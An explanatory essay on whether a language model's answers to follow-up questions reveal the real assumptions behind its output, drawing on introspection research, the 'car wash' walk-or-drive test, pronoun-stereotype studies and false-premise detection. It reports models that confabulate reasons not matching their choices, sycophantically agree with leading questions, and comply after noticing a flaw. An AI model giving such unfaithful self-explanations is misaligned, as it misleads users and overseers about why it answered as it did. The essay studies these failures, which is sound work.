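# Questioning a language model about the assumptions behind its answers

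## What a follow-up question can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that continues text, answering a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The answer often rests on things the prompt never stated. Asked "how long should I boil an egg?", a model may reply "eight minutes", which makes sense only if the water is already boiling and the kitchen is near sea level. The obvious way to uncover such an assumption is to ask about it, for example, "did you assume I live near sea level?" Models answer such questions readily and fluently. It is harder to tell how far the reply explains where "eight minutes" came from, and that depends first on what happens inside the model when it receives the second question.

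### How a model answers a question about its own answer

A language model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. An early pick can change the rest of the answer, so each answer is a sample of the many that the same prompt can produce.

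How widely a model's samples vary depends on its training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) drew 50 samples for each of eight open-ended prompts, one of which asked the model to think of a food and explain what made it interesting. They compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with a version trained further as an assistant. The assistant version's answers covered far fewer topics on all eight prompts. Even so, each answer is only one sample, and an assumption behind it may be absent from the next.

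The model retains nothing between messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as independent and stateless. A conversation works because the software sends the earlier messages again with the new one. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models. When the question about sea level arrives, the model gets a short transcript of the egg question, the answer "eight minutes", and the new question.

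Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Whether that text is kept for the next turn depends on the system. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows a conversation in which the questions and answers carry over but the reasoning is dropped. On some Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, earlier reasoning stays available if the developer's code sends it back. If the reasoning has been dropped, the model has to explain its answer without it.

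A stranger with the transcript and a cookbook could also reply that eight minutes assumes a kitchen near sea level, and so could a different model. A correct reply shows that a reader can recover the assumption from the text, but it leaves open whether altitude played any part in producing "eight minutes". Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the general point that conversation alone cannot separate real introspection from confabulation, an invented account that sounds right. Lindsey's definition of introspection therefore excludes any self-description that the model could have inferred from its own earlier outputs.

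However, a model could in principle have privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that no outsider could get from the prompt and the output. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and stores some of them for use in processing later tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes how later text leaves the internal states of earlier tokens unchanged. The numbers behind "eight" are therefore still there when the follow-up question comes. If the system has discarded them, recomputing them from the transcript gives the same numbers, unless something earlier in the text has changed, as it does when the chain of thought is dropped. The stranger with the cookbook has none of these numbers. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given reply uses them.

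The experiments change a model's internal numbers without changing the visible text. In one of Lindsey's, Claude Opus 4.1 was given a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter filled in the model's answer, "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it processed the original sentence, and the model accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern only at the later question did not have a similar effect. The verdict therefore depended on something that no reader of the transcript could see. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, so the same reply combined a verdict that had some basis in the model's internal state with an explanation that had none. Lindsey calls the model's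 ability to report on its internal state highly unreliable.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. They planted a concept in the stored numbers for the first turn of a conversation, stopped interfering, and asked a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whether anyone had planted one. With the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without a planted concept and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might reach its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% without a planted concept to 39.9% with one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether something had altered their computation, and none did better than chance. Yet in two of them, a simple classifier reading the same internal numbers detected the change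 with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. The studies used different models, alterations and prompts, so they need not conflict. Together they suggest that the information is often present but only sometimes reaches the reply. A user asking a follow-up question in a chat window can't tell whether it did.

### Three kinds of assumption

An implicit assumption, in the sense used here, is something the prompt leaves out, or mentions only as a premise, that the answer needs in order to make sense. It comes in three kinds:

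- An unstated fact about the situation. "Eight minutes" for an egg takes a kitchen near sea level for granted.
- An accepted premise. A model that explains why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity has accepted that he did (he won it chiefly for his work on the photoelectric effect).
- A picture of the source, the person, group or process whose output the model has to produce. A model that writes a hotel guest's complaint about a dropped conference call has pictured a business traveller.

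Anyone can look up whether the first two are wrong, but usually not the third, since the term "hotel guest" doesn't exclude business travellers. Only a batch of samples would show whether the model's hotel guests are nearly always business travellers.

A follow-up question may get the model to state an assumption of any kind. Testing whether the assumption affected the answer requires a reworded prompt, which repeats the original request from scratch with one thing changed. Suppose the new prompt puts the kitchen at 3,000 metres, where water boils at about 90 °C and eggs cook more slowly. If the answer rises from eight minutes to ten or eleven, altitude affects it. If it stays at eight, the model can state the assumption when asked and still give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Some experiments score two such versions together, as paired prompts.

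Comparing one answer to each version would not settle the matter, because a model's answers can differ even when the prompt is the same. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that even removing a comma can change a model's output, so an answer may shift because of the wording rather than the fact it conveys.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

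When the follow-up question is "why?", the model replies with a self-explanation, its own statement of why it gave an answer. Researchers judge such statements on two separate qualities. Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it convinces people or matches the way people reason, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines faithfulness in nearly the same way.

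An explanation can have either quality without the other. A model might use a wrong cooking time and give that same time in its explanation, which would then be faithful even though the answer was bad. Or it might answer "eight minutes" because that is the most common figure in the recipes it learned from, but explain the answer by the temperature at which egg white sets, which a cook would find nothing wrong with even though it isn't how the model got the answer.

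Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. The first is that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, though such an absolute claim looks too strong after Lindsey's "bread" experiment. The second is that asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. The third includes sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, which can distort answers to follow-up questions such as "Did you assume I live near sea level?" The question suggests an answer, and a sycophantic model will say yes whether or not it made that assumption.

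### Testimony or behaviour

A questioner can treat a model's reply as testimony and believe it, as they might believe a colleague who explains a decision. Alternatively, they can treat it as behaviour and compare it with what the model does when the prompt changes.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by TsviBT on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the first use rests on a mistake. In TsviBT's view, a person who asserts something believes it for reasons, risks some reputation on it, and stays available for cross-examination, so listeners can learn over time whom to trust about what. Nobody does this for a sentence a model produces. TsviBT was mainly objecting to people who publish model text as if a person had written it, but the argument applies at least as strongly to self-explanations, where the listener has little to go on except the speaker's word.

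One commenter objected that anybody who uses these models can see thought processes behind the words. TsviBT granted that models have the states they need for grammar and for facts about Baghdad, but not the deeper states that produce new concepts. That disagreement is hard to settle. Another commenter made a better objection in passing, that a recent paper from Anthropic seemed to imply that model text is at least sometimes testimony. This objection doesn't require any claim about minds. People rely on a thermometer because its reading depends on the temperature, even though it has no reputation to lose and can't discuss the reading. Similarly, if a model's report depends on the state it describes, the report carries information about that state, whether or not there is anyone to assert it.

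This is the best reply to the essay, and it works, but it means treating a model's self-reports as behaviour after all. People trust a thermometer because someone has checked it against known temperatures, and on this view trust in a model's self-reports has to come from the same sort of checking.

A third commenter compared two cases. A 2,000-digit number that disproved the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim in arithmetic, would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, because anyone could verify it. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of abuses would be worthless if a model had written it, because its value depends on the accounts coming from veterans. A model's statement "I assumed you live near sea level" is like the veterans' accounts until somebody reruns the prompt with a high-altitude location and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and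 colleagues reach a similar position. They recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to examine, useful for identifying assumptions and alternatives, rather than as records of how the model reached its conclusion.

### Shoppers and stockings

People are unreliable witnesses to their own reasoning too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic demonstration. In one study, presented to passersby in a shop as a consumer survey, 52 people looked at a row of four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and then explained why. The pairs were identical, so plausible reasons such as knit, sheerness or weave could not have distinguished them. Position did affect the choice, and shoppers preferred the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position spontaneously, and when the interviewer asked whether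 it might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

In another of the studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Asked why they had said Tide, students talked about the box, or about what their mothers used. Asked the more pointed question of whether the word pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. But the number of students who reported an effect did not match the number who had probably been influenced. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for one the number who did was 244% of the number the pairs had probably influenced.

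Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about a choice report causes they judge would plausibly lead to it, rather than consulting a memory of how they made it. The best evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which participants read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how much various details had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a rating. The two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, with the participants' reports correlating with the true effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the participants' accuracy was close to zero, and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's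 guess. By the same standard, a model's report about its assumptions must be more accurate than the guess of a stranger who has read the transcript.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people never have access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that the process is the proper target of introspection. This argument may well defend introspection against some of the conclusions people have drawn from the study, but it helps less with a question about what influenced an answer, because that question is about causes.

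The study of shoppers shows that fluent, sincere reasons can come from general knowledge of what usually causes what. A language model has absorbed a great deal of that knowledge from its training text, though the study is not evidence about how a model produces its replies. Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that such reasons will be right when the real influence is easy to notice and looks like a plausible cause. If the same holds for models, a correct explanation that names the obvious cause is little evidence that the model has access to what produced its answer, and the cases worth testing are those where an outsider would not guess the real influence.

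## The car wash question: an unstated fact that changes the answer

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who posts as Kévin told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. Any outsider would think of this requirement, unlike the position of a pair of stockings, so a model that names it when asked doesn't show that it has privileged access to its own processing. The question is useful for the simpler test of whether a requirement that a model can easily name affected its answer.

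### How models have answered since February

Within days, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, requiring each to pick "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 42 picked "walk". Over ten attempts each, five models picked "drive" every time, 15 picked it some of the time, and 33 never did. The polling firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% picked "drive". Only seven of the models picked it at a higher rate.

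Some of the models' written reasons didn't fit their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, and then picked "walk". Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly picked "drive" on the single attempt, but it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. On its next ten attempts it made the same argument and picked "walk" every time. Because Sonar gave this argument with both answers, the argument is very unlikely to have determined its choice.

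By May the results depended heavily on whether a model wrote out its reasoning first. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) used ordinary chat apps to test a version with the car wash 100 feet away. Each setting got one attempt, and 30 of 51 runs gave the right answer. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 all answered "walk" with reasoning off and "drive" with it on, while GPT-5.4 answered "walk" both times. Claude Opus 4.7, left to choose how much to reason, answered "drive". Chris Hay of IBM had already said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the failures typically came from smaller models or ones with reasoning off. Reasoning didn't always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its chain of thought, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". Less than a week later it got the question right.

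Some models still failed in the summer. In July, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested ten models on 16 questions of the same type, in which some object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, but GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%. An undated poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, split 22 to 12 in favour of walking. The May and July tests don't cover models released in the autumn of 2026. Success on the original wording is also weaker evidence than it was in February, because the question is now famous and developers may have trained their models on it. Horrocks concedes that this could explain why the Claude models did well.

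### Supplying the facts or stating the task

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested what would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer correctly. Jo set the distance at 100 metres and ran 20 trials in each of six conditions, at a temperature of 0.7 so that answers could vary. The first condition was the question alone, the second also told the model to act as an expert adviser, and the other four built on that role in different ways.

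One of them added that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. Another had the model work through the four STAR steps used in job interview coaching, which are situation, task, action and result. Whenever the first answer did not clearly recommend driving, Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| Added to the question | "Drive" at first | Corrected after the follow-up |
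|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Adviser role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts about user and car | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and four steps | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, four steps and facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 | none needed |

The four steps raised the model's success rate from 0% to 85% without giving it any new information, while the facts about Sarah's car raised it only to 30%. Jo attributes the difference to the second step, in which the model has to write down the task before recommending anything. The stated task was about the car in all 17 successes, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three failures, for instance getting "yourself and your car" there efficiently. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation.

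This fits the numbers, but the model wrote the task statement and the recommendation in the same run, so a common cause may have led it both to focus on the car in the statement and to recommend driving. Jo could have tested for this by writing the task statement for the model, making it about the car in some runs and about the person in others. The experiment also used one question and one model.

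The 30% matters more for this subject than the 85%. Stating where the car is amounts to rewording the prompt, and it had an effect, since the adviser never said "drive" without the added facts. But most answers were still wrong when the prompt said the car was in the driveway, so a missing fact cannot be the whole explanation.

### A follow-up question that gives the answer away

When Jo asked the follow-up after the bare question, the model corrected 95% of its wrong answers. That rate alone doesn't show that the model already had the information that the car had to be at the car wash and only needed prompting to use it.

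Jo admits that the question is leading. It repeats the purpose of the trip and implies that walking doesn't fit it. A reader could work out from the question alone that the car needs to be at the car wash. The model can also infer from it that the user is unhappy with the answer, which invites sycophancy. *Methodology*, the page that sets out Horrocks's rules, bans follow-ups because on a second turn the model can draw on its own first answer and the user's reaction, which makes it a different test.

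So the 95% shows that Sonnet 4.5 can work out the requirement once someone points to it, but not that the requirement played any part in the first answer, or that the model had considered and dismissed it. Jo suggests "Are you sure?" as a more neutral challenge. It doesn't mention the car or the washing, although it still expresses doubt. "What does your answer take for granted?" would be better, because a model could answer it without changing its recommendation. Jo tried neither question, and asked the leading one only after wrong answers, so the study cannot show how often the leading question would have led the model to abandon a correct answer.

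Failures that came with a four-step argument were harder to correct. Jo again attributes this to earlier text constraining what follows. A loose answer about a pleasant short walk gives the model little to contradict. After a four-step failure, the model has to contradict its own statement of the task, the action it chose to suit that task and the result it predicted, all of which favour walking. Jo advises aiming the correction at the step that went wrong, which was the statement of the task.

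That is a reasonable guess about how models work, but it rests on four answers. The model corrected two of them, compared with 53 of 54 in the conditions without the four steps. The four answers were also unusual because they were wrong despite a prompt that nearly always worked, and whatever caused the original errors may also have interfered with the corrections.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale how often models notice a problem but don't act on it. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with figures that encourage calculation. A separate model judged the responses of 12 models. GLM-5.1 noticed the flaw but went along with the request in 44% of its responses, and noticed and refused in only 27%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, the figures were 13.5%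 and 54.8%. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a model had already failed on, so the failure rates are much higher than everyday use would produce.

Wu and colleagues then took the responses in which four of the models had noticed the flaw but complied anyway, and asked those models about the flaw again without the original task. Each model got more than 90% right. They interpret this as evidence that the models knew about the flaw but the task had suppressed that knowledge. That interpretation is fair for these cases, but the high rate is not very surprising, because the judge had selected responses that already mentioned the problem.

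### The same steps inside a longer prompt

Jo had come across the car wash question while testing InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, contained the same four steps along with more than 60 lines of other material. In a second paper two weeks later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested whether the steps still worked in that longer prompt, this time on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

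With the original ten-line prompt, Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and then in 100 out of 100. Inside the InterviewMate prompt, it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one user's profile and 6 of 20 with another's. Jo blames the drop on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before working through the steps. In one manual test, the response began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash to get washed, and ended by advising the user to drive.

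That response illustrates Jo's explanation very well, but it doesn't seem to have been typical. Jo also searched every response for a statement that the car had to be there, and found it in none of the 20 trials with the first profile and seven of the 20 with the second. If the steps had worked but come too late, the requirement should have appeared later in most responses. Perhaps the long prompt prevented the reasoning altogether. It cast the model as a job candidate and asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps.

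Jo also never put the bare question to Sonnet 4.6, so the perfect score with the short prompt may be due as much to the newer model as to the steps. Either way, the score clearly fell sharply inside the long prompt, so a prompt that brings out an assumption in a clean test may fail to do so in a real product.

### Varying the distance

Jo's experiments changed what the model had to write. Li and colleagues instead changed the distance and watched how the preference for walking moved. They used seven models whose internal workings are open to download, which allowed them to read off exact probabilities without drawing samples. After each question they added the word "Final:" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with "walk" and with "drive". Their score is

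s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A score of zero means the two words are equally likely, and a positive score means "walk" is more likely. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive".

At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. Li and colleagues then tested 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and, as a comparison, for a trip to a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but driving to the car wash is right at every distance. A model that based its answer on where the car has to be would always favour driving, giving a score below zero, and Li and colleagues expected that score to stay the same as the distance changed.

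In each model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance, much as the preference for walking to get coffee did, but from a lower starting point. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Across the seven models, the car wash lowered the score by between 2.0 and 10.1 on average, and the six that failed did not switch to driving until between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement influences the decision but does not determine it.

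The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" to all six phrasings, which would pass on the usual scoring. But it only weakly favoured walking to begin with, scoring just 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. A downward shift of about the same size as in several of the failing models was enough to bring its score below zero. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different prompt format, the same model answered "drive" once in ten attempts.

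Parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues stress that the car wash and coffee lines correlate at 0.80 or more, but any two lines that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. A slope is not a mistake in itself either, because there are two good reasons to drive at 10 kilometres, and a model might well be surer of its answer there. The points where the lines cross zero are stronger evidence of a mistake. A model that answers "walk" at 100 metres and "drive" at 3 kilometres is basing its answer on distance, which has no bearing on the question. However, these models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and in Horrocks's runs reasoning often changed the answer.

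Even with those limits, the sweeps show why a correct answer is only weak evidence that a model used the requirement. Sonnet 4.5 could explain the requirement as soon as Jo pointed to it, and GPT-OSS-120B could recommend driving, yet the choices in the sweeps mostly followed the distance. To find out whether the requirement affects a model's answer, somebody has to change the question so that the requirement no longer applies and see whether the answer changes.

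### Washing the car or buying a gift card

Suppose the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead. The distance is the same, but the car can stay at home. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now answer "walk", while a model that answers "drive" to any question of this kind will do so again. The first question can't distinguish these models because both answer "drive".

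Li and colleagues wrote such pairs for a benchmark of 500 prompts and tested 14 models on it. The models averaged 84% on questions where a hidden requirement applied and 74% on versions without it, so some of their correct answers probably came from a tendency to answer cautiously. But the paired questions often differed in more than the requirement. The gift card version, for example, replaces a road trip with a friend's birthday.

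A cleaner test uses 100 pairs of scenarios whose wording barely differs. In one pair, the only change is from a couch to a lamp, which matters because most people can carry a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair was kept only if at least four agreed on the best action in each case. The car wash scenario failed this check, even after a rewrite, so the scores that follow come from other everyday choices.

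Each pair has a cautious option, the one that satisfies the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues write pA for the share of answers that choose it when the requirement applies, and pR for the share that still choose it after the edit has removed the requirement. They call the difference selectivity:

S = pA − pR.

A perfect answerer takes the cautious option whenever it is needed and never otherwise, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. Always taking it gives 0 (1 − 1), as does never taking it (0 − 0) or tossing a coin (0.5 − 0.5). GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table gives results for four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, and for their human raters.

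| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same people's judgements decided which pairs went into the test. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, which would put it first on an ordinary benchmark, but it also acted on requirements that weren't there and came fourth. All ten models acted on absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. They still often missed real requirements on questions like the car wash one, though. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46%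 of the time on average.

Jo's 85% may not show that Sonnet 4.5 became more selective, because Jo asked only about washing the car, never about an errand that needed no car. The four steps might have made the model think about the task, or they might only have made it more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction on four other models, telling them to break the goal into steps or resources before answering. Selectivity rose by 0.04 in DeepSeek R1, fell by 0.06 in GPT-OSS-120B and hardly changed in the other two. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it choose the cautious option more often when nothing called for it, and its selectivity fell by 0.04. Jo's result may still hold, since none of the four models was Sonnet 4.5 and most had less room to improve than a model starting from zero. Testing it would require also asking Sonnet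 4.5 about an errand that needs no car, such as buying a gift card.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers from the paired test. When the instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. This suggests that a model may apply a requirement mentioned in its prompt whether or not it is relevant, which is one more reason to be wary of a leading follow-up question that supplies the requirement.

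### Was the car already there?

"Walk" can be reasonably defended. The question is about how a person should travel and doesn't specify where the car is, so the car could already be at the car wash. Some people who saw the challenge online blamed the prompt for being unclear, and more than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents also chose "walk". A chatbot can plausibly offer the same defence when a user objects.

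*The Car Wash Test*, an essay on Substack, replies that listeners fill such gaps with defaults: unless told otherwise, they assume that the user is with the car and that the car runs. A model could always ask where the car is, but Hay told IBM that constant questions like that would soon become annoying. The default reading seems right about what the user means, but it doesn't show whether the models interpreted the question differently. The sweeps help determine that.

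The car wash line is lower than the coffee line in all seven models, which suggests that they don't simply assume the car is already at the car wash. If they did, the trip would be much the same errand as going for coffee, and the two lines should roughly coincide. A fixed uncertainty about where the car is doesn't explain the gap either. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score of 4.9 means a 99.3% chance of "walk" over "drive". If that came from being 99.3% confident that the car was already there, the model would treat the trip almost exactly like one for coffee and switch to driving at about the same distance, 5 kilometres, but it had switched by 2 kilometres. The other five models that said "walk" also switched earlier for the car wash than for coffee, although each had started out at least ten to one in favour of walking. Uncertainty about the car could explain these results only if the model's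 guess about where it is changed with the distance, and distance would then still be deciding the answer.

One weakness of this argument is that a coffee shop has nothing to do with cars, so the word "car" alone might make a model more likely to answer "drive" and lower the line, regardless of where the model assumed the car was. A sweep using the gift card errand would have controlled for that, but Li and colleagues used only the coffee shop.

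Jo's trials with Sarah's Honda rule out this defence by placing the car in the driveway. Sonnet 4.5 still failed to recommend driving in 14 of those 20 trials. If someone had asked it to explain its answer to the bare question, and it had replied that it assumed the car was already at the car wash, that explanation would have been plausible but probably wrong for most of its answers.

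## Ambiguous sentences and false premises: what models notice only when asked

In the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", either person could have been late. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four language models sentences like this and asked who was late. They then asked, "Could 'she' refer to the other person instead?" Those models are long out of date, but the design still shows that the reason a model gives for its answer can differ from the actual reason.

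### Doctors, nurses and pronouns

Kotek and colleagues used 15 sentences, each pairing an occupation that English speakers tend to think of as male with one they tend to think of as female. They wrote four versions of each sentence by swapping the two people and changing "she" to "he", and gave every version to each model three times in fresh sessions. Comparing the answers across versions helps show how a model chooses. A model that always picks the subject of the sentence will change its answer when the people trade places, but not when the pronoun changes. In a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, a model that rates the nurse as likelier to be in trouble for lateness will pick the nurse all four times. Only a model that matches pronouns to stereotypes will pick the nurse for "she" and the doctor for "he", whichever comes first.

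Most answers fitted the stereotype. With "she" in the sentence, the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation, and with "he" they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. When names made the answer clear, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models could ignore the stereotype, and they picked the person who fitted the pronoun at least 97% of the time. But they pointed out the ambiguity of the original sentences in only 5% of their first answers.

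When asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the models agreed in 64%, 82% and 85% of cases. The fourth agreed in 26% and mostly replied that its first answer was the only possible one. The follow-up did bring out something missing from the first answers, but it also supplied the second reading, much as Jo's follow-up supplied the purpose of the trip to the car wash. Kotek and colleagues report asking their follow-up question only about ambiguous sentences. If they had also asked whether "she" could be "John, the nurse", the replies would have shown whether the models recognised ambiguity or just tended to agree.

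Kotek and colleagues sorted 720 model replies by the explanation they gave, and 137 gave a grammatical one. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" can't go home until the grading is done. A model said "he" was the professor because the pronoun refers to the closest noun. When "he" was changed to "she", the model picked the teaching assistant and gave the same reason. The professor is the closer noun in both versions, so closeness cannot explain why the answer changed.

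Another 89 replies relied openly on the stereotype, for example by claiming that the nurse was the only female person in the sentence. These replies are wrong about English, but they are probably more faithful self-explanations than the grammatical ones, because the stereotype is what changed the answers.

Later studies use different tasks, so they can't show whether today's models would do better on this one. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten newer models wrote stories about people in various jobs, and women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Six of 16 showed no gender preference on one test of pronouns and occupations, but three of those six favoured gender stereotypes on another, so a good score on one measure of gender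 bias is weak evidence of a good score on the next.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) is the study most similar to the 2023 one. It adds language learners' mistakes to sentences whose context does make clear whom the pronoun refers to. In its published examples, models that had interpreted the error-free sentence correctly switched to the stereotyped occupation in most attempts after the errors were added. One model explained that "his" must mean the lawyer because the lawyer was the subject. The explanations resemble those in the 2023 study, but the examples illustrate failures, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

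### Questions that take something false for granted

Some questions contain a false assumption. "When did they stop using lead in pencils?" makes sense only if pencils once contained lead, but they never did, since pencil "lead" is graphite. Linguists call a claim built into a sentence a presupposition, and a word like "stop" its trigger. To identify a presupposition, they negate the sentence or turn it into a yes-or-no question and check whether the claim is still implied. "They didn't stop using lead in pencils" and "Did they stop using lead in pencils?" both still imply that pencils once contained lead. An ordinary answer therefore can't correct the mistake, because giving any date accepts the premise, and so does saying "they never stopped". A good answer has to say that pencils never contained lead.

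The pencil question appears in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025). In the paper's method, GPT-4o first lists a question's atomic assumptions, the separate small claims that the person asking seems to believe. It lists 4.7 per question on average. For the pencil question, the assumptions are that pencils were once made with lead, that they no longer contain it, and that people stopped using it at a specific time. A search then retrieves up to ten relevant sentences from Wikipedia. The model judges each assumption separately, and the question passes only if all of them are true. Here the first and third fail, so the user also learns which assumptions are wrong.

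Rewording the question as a statement and checking whether it is true would miss some of these cases. "Why can bald people still grow beards?" contains the true statement that bald people can grow beards, but the "why" rests on the false belief that scalp hair and facial hair are the same.

Wang and Blanco used three collections of questions, some of which are flawed because they make false assumptions. (QA)² has 602 questions from Google searches, and half are flawed. CREPE has 8,444 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a quarter are flawed. FalseQA has 4,730 written by paid workers, and half are flawed, such as "What is the length of the air?" The table gives GPT-4o's scores for spotting the flawed questions. The scores for CREPE are F1 scores, which combine missed flaws and false alarms into one number out of 100, and the others are percentages correct.

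| What GPT-4o judged | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| The whole question, with evidence | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| Each assumption | 71.4 | 69.5 | 82.9 |
| Each assumption, with evidence | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |

The third row matters most for questioning a model. Splitting the question gave GPT-4o no outside information, yet its score rose by seven points on CREPE and nine on FalseQA. In those collections, at least some of its failures on whole questions can't have come from missing knowledge, because the model rejected the premise when it was given as a separate claim. On (QA)², splitting didn't help, and searching for evidence about the whole question worked best.

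Splitting also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a model wrongly rejects each sound assumption with a 5% probability, independently of the others, it will reject 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) of sound questions with five assumptions. Of the errors that Wang and Blanco examined from their best approach on FalseQA, 87.5% were false alarms. They attribute this to the unnatural wording of FalseQA's sound questions, which is plausible, but rejecting a question whenever one assumption fails would also increase false alarms.

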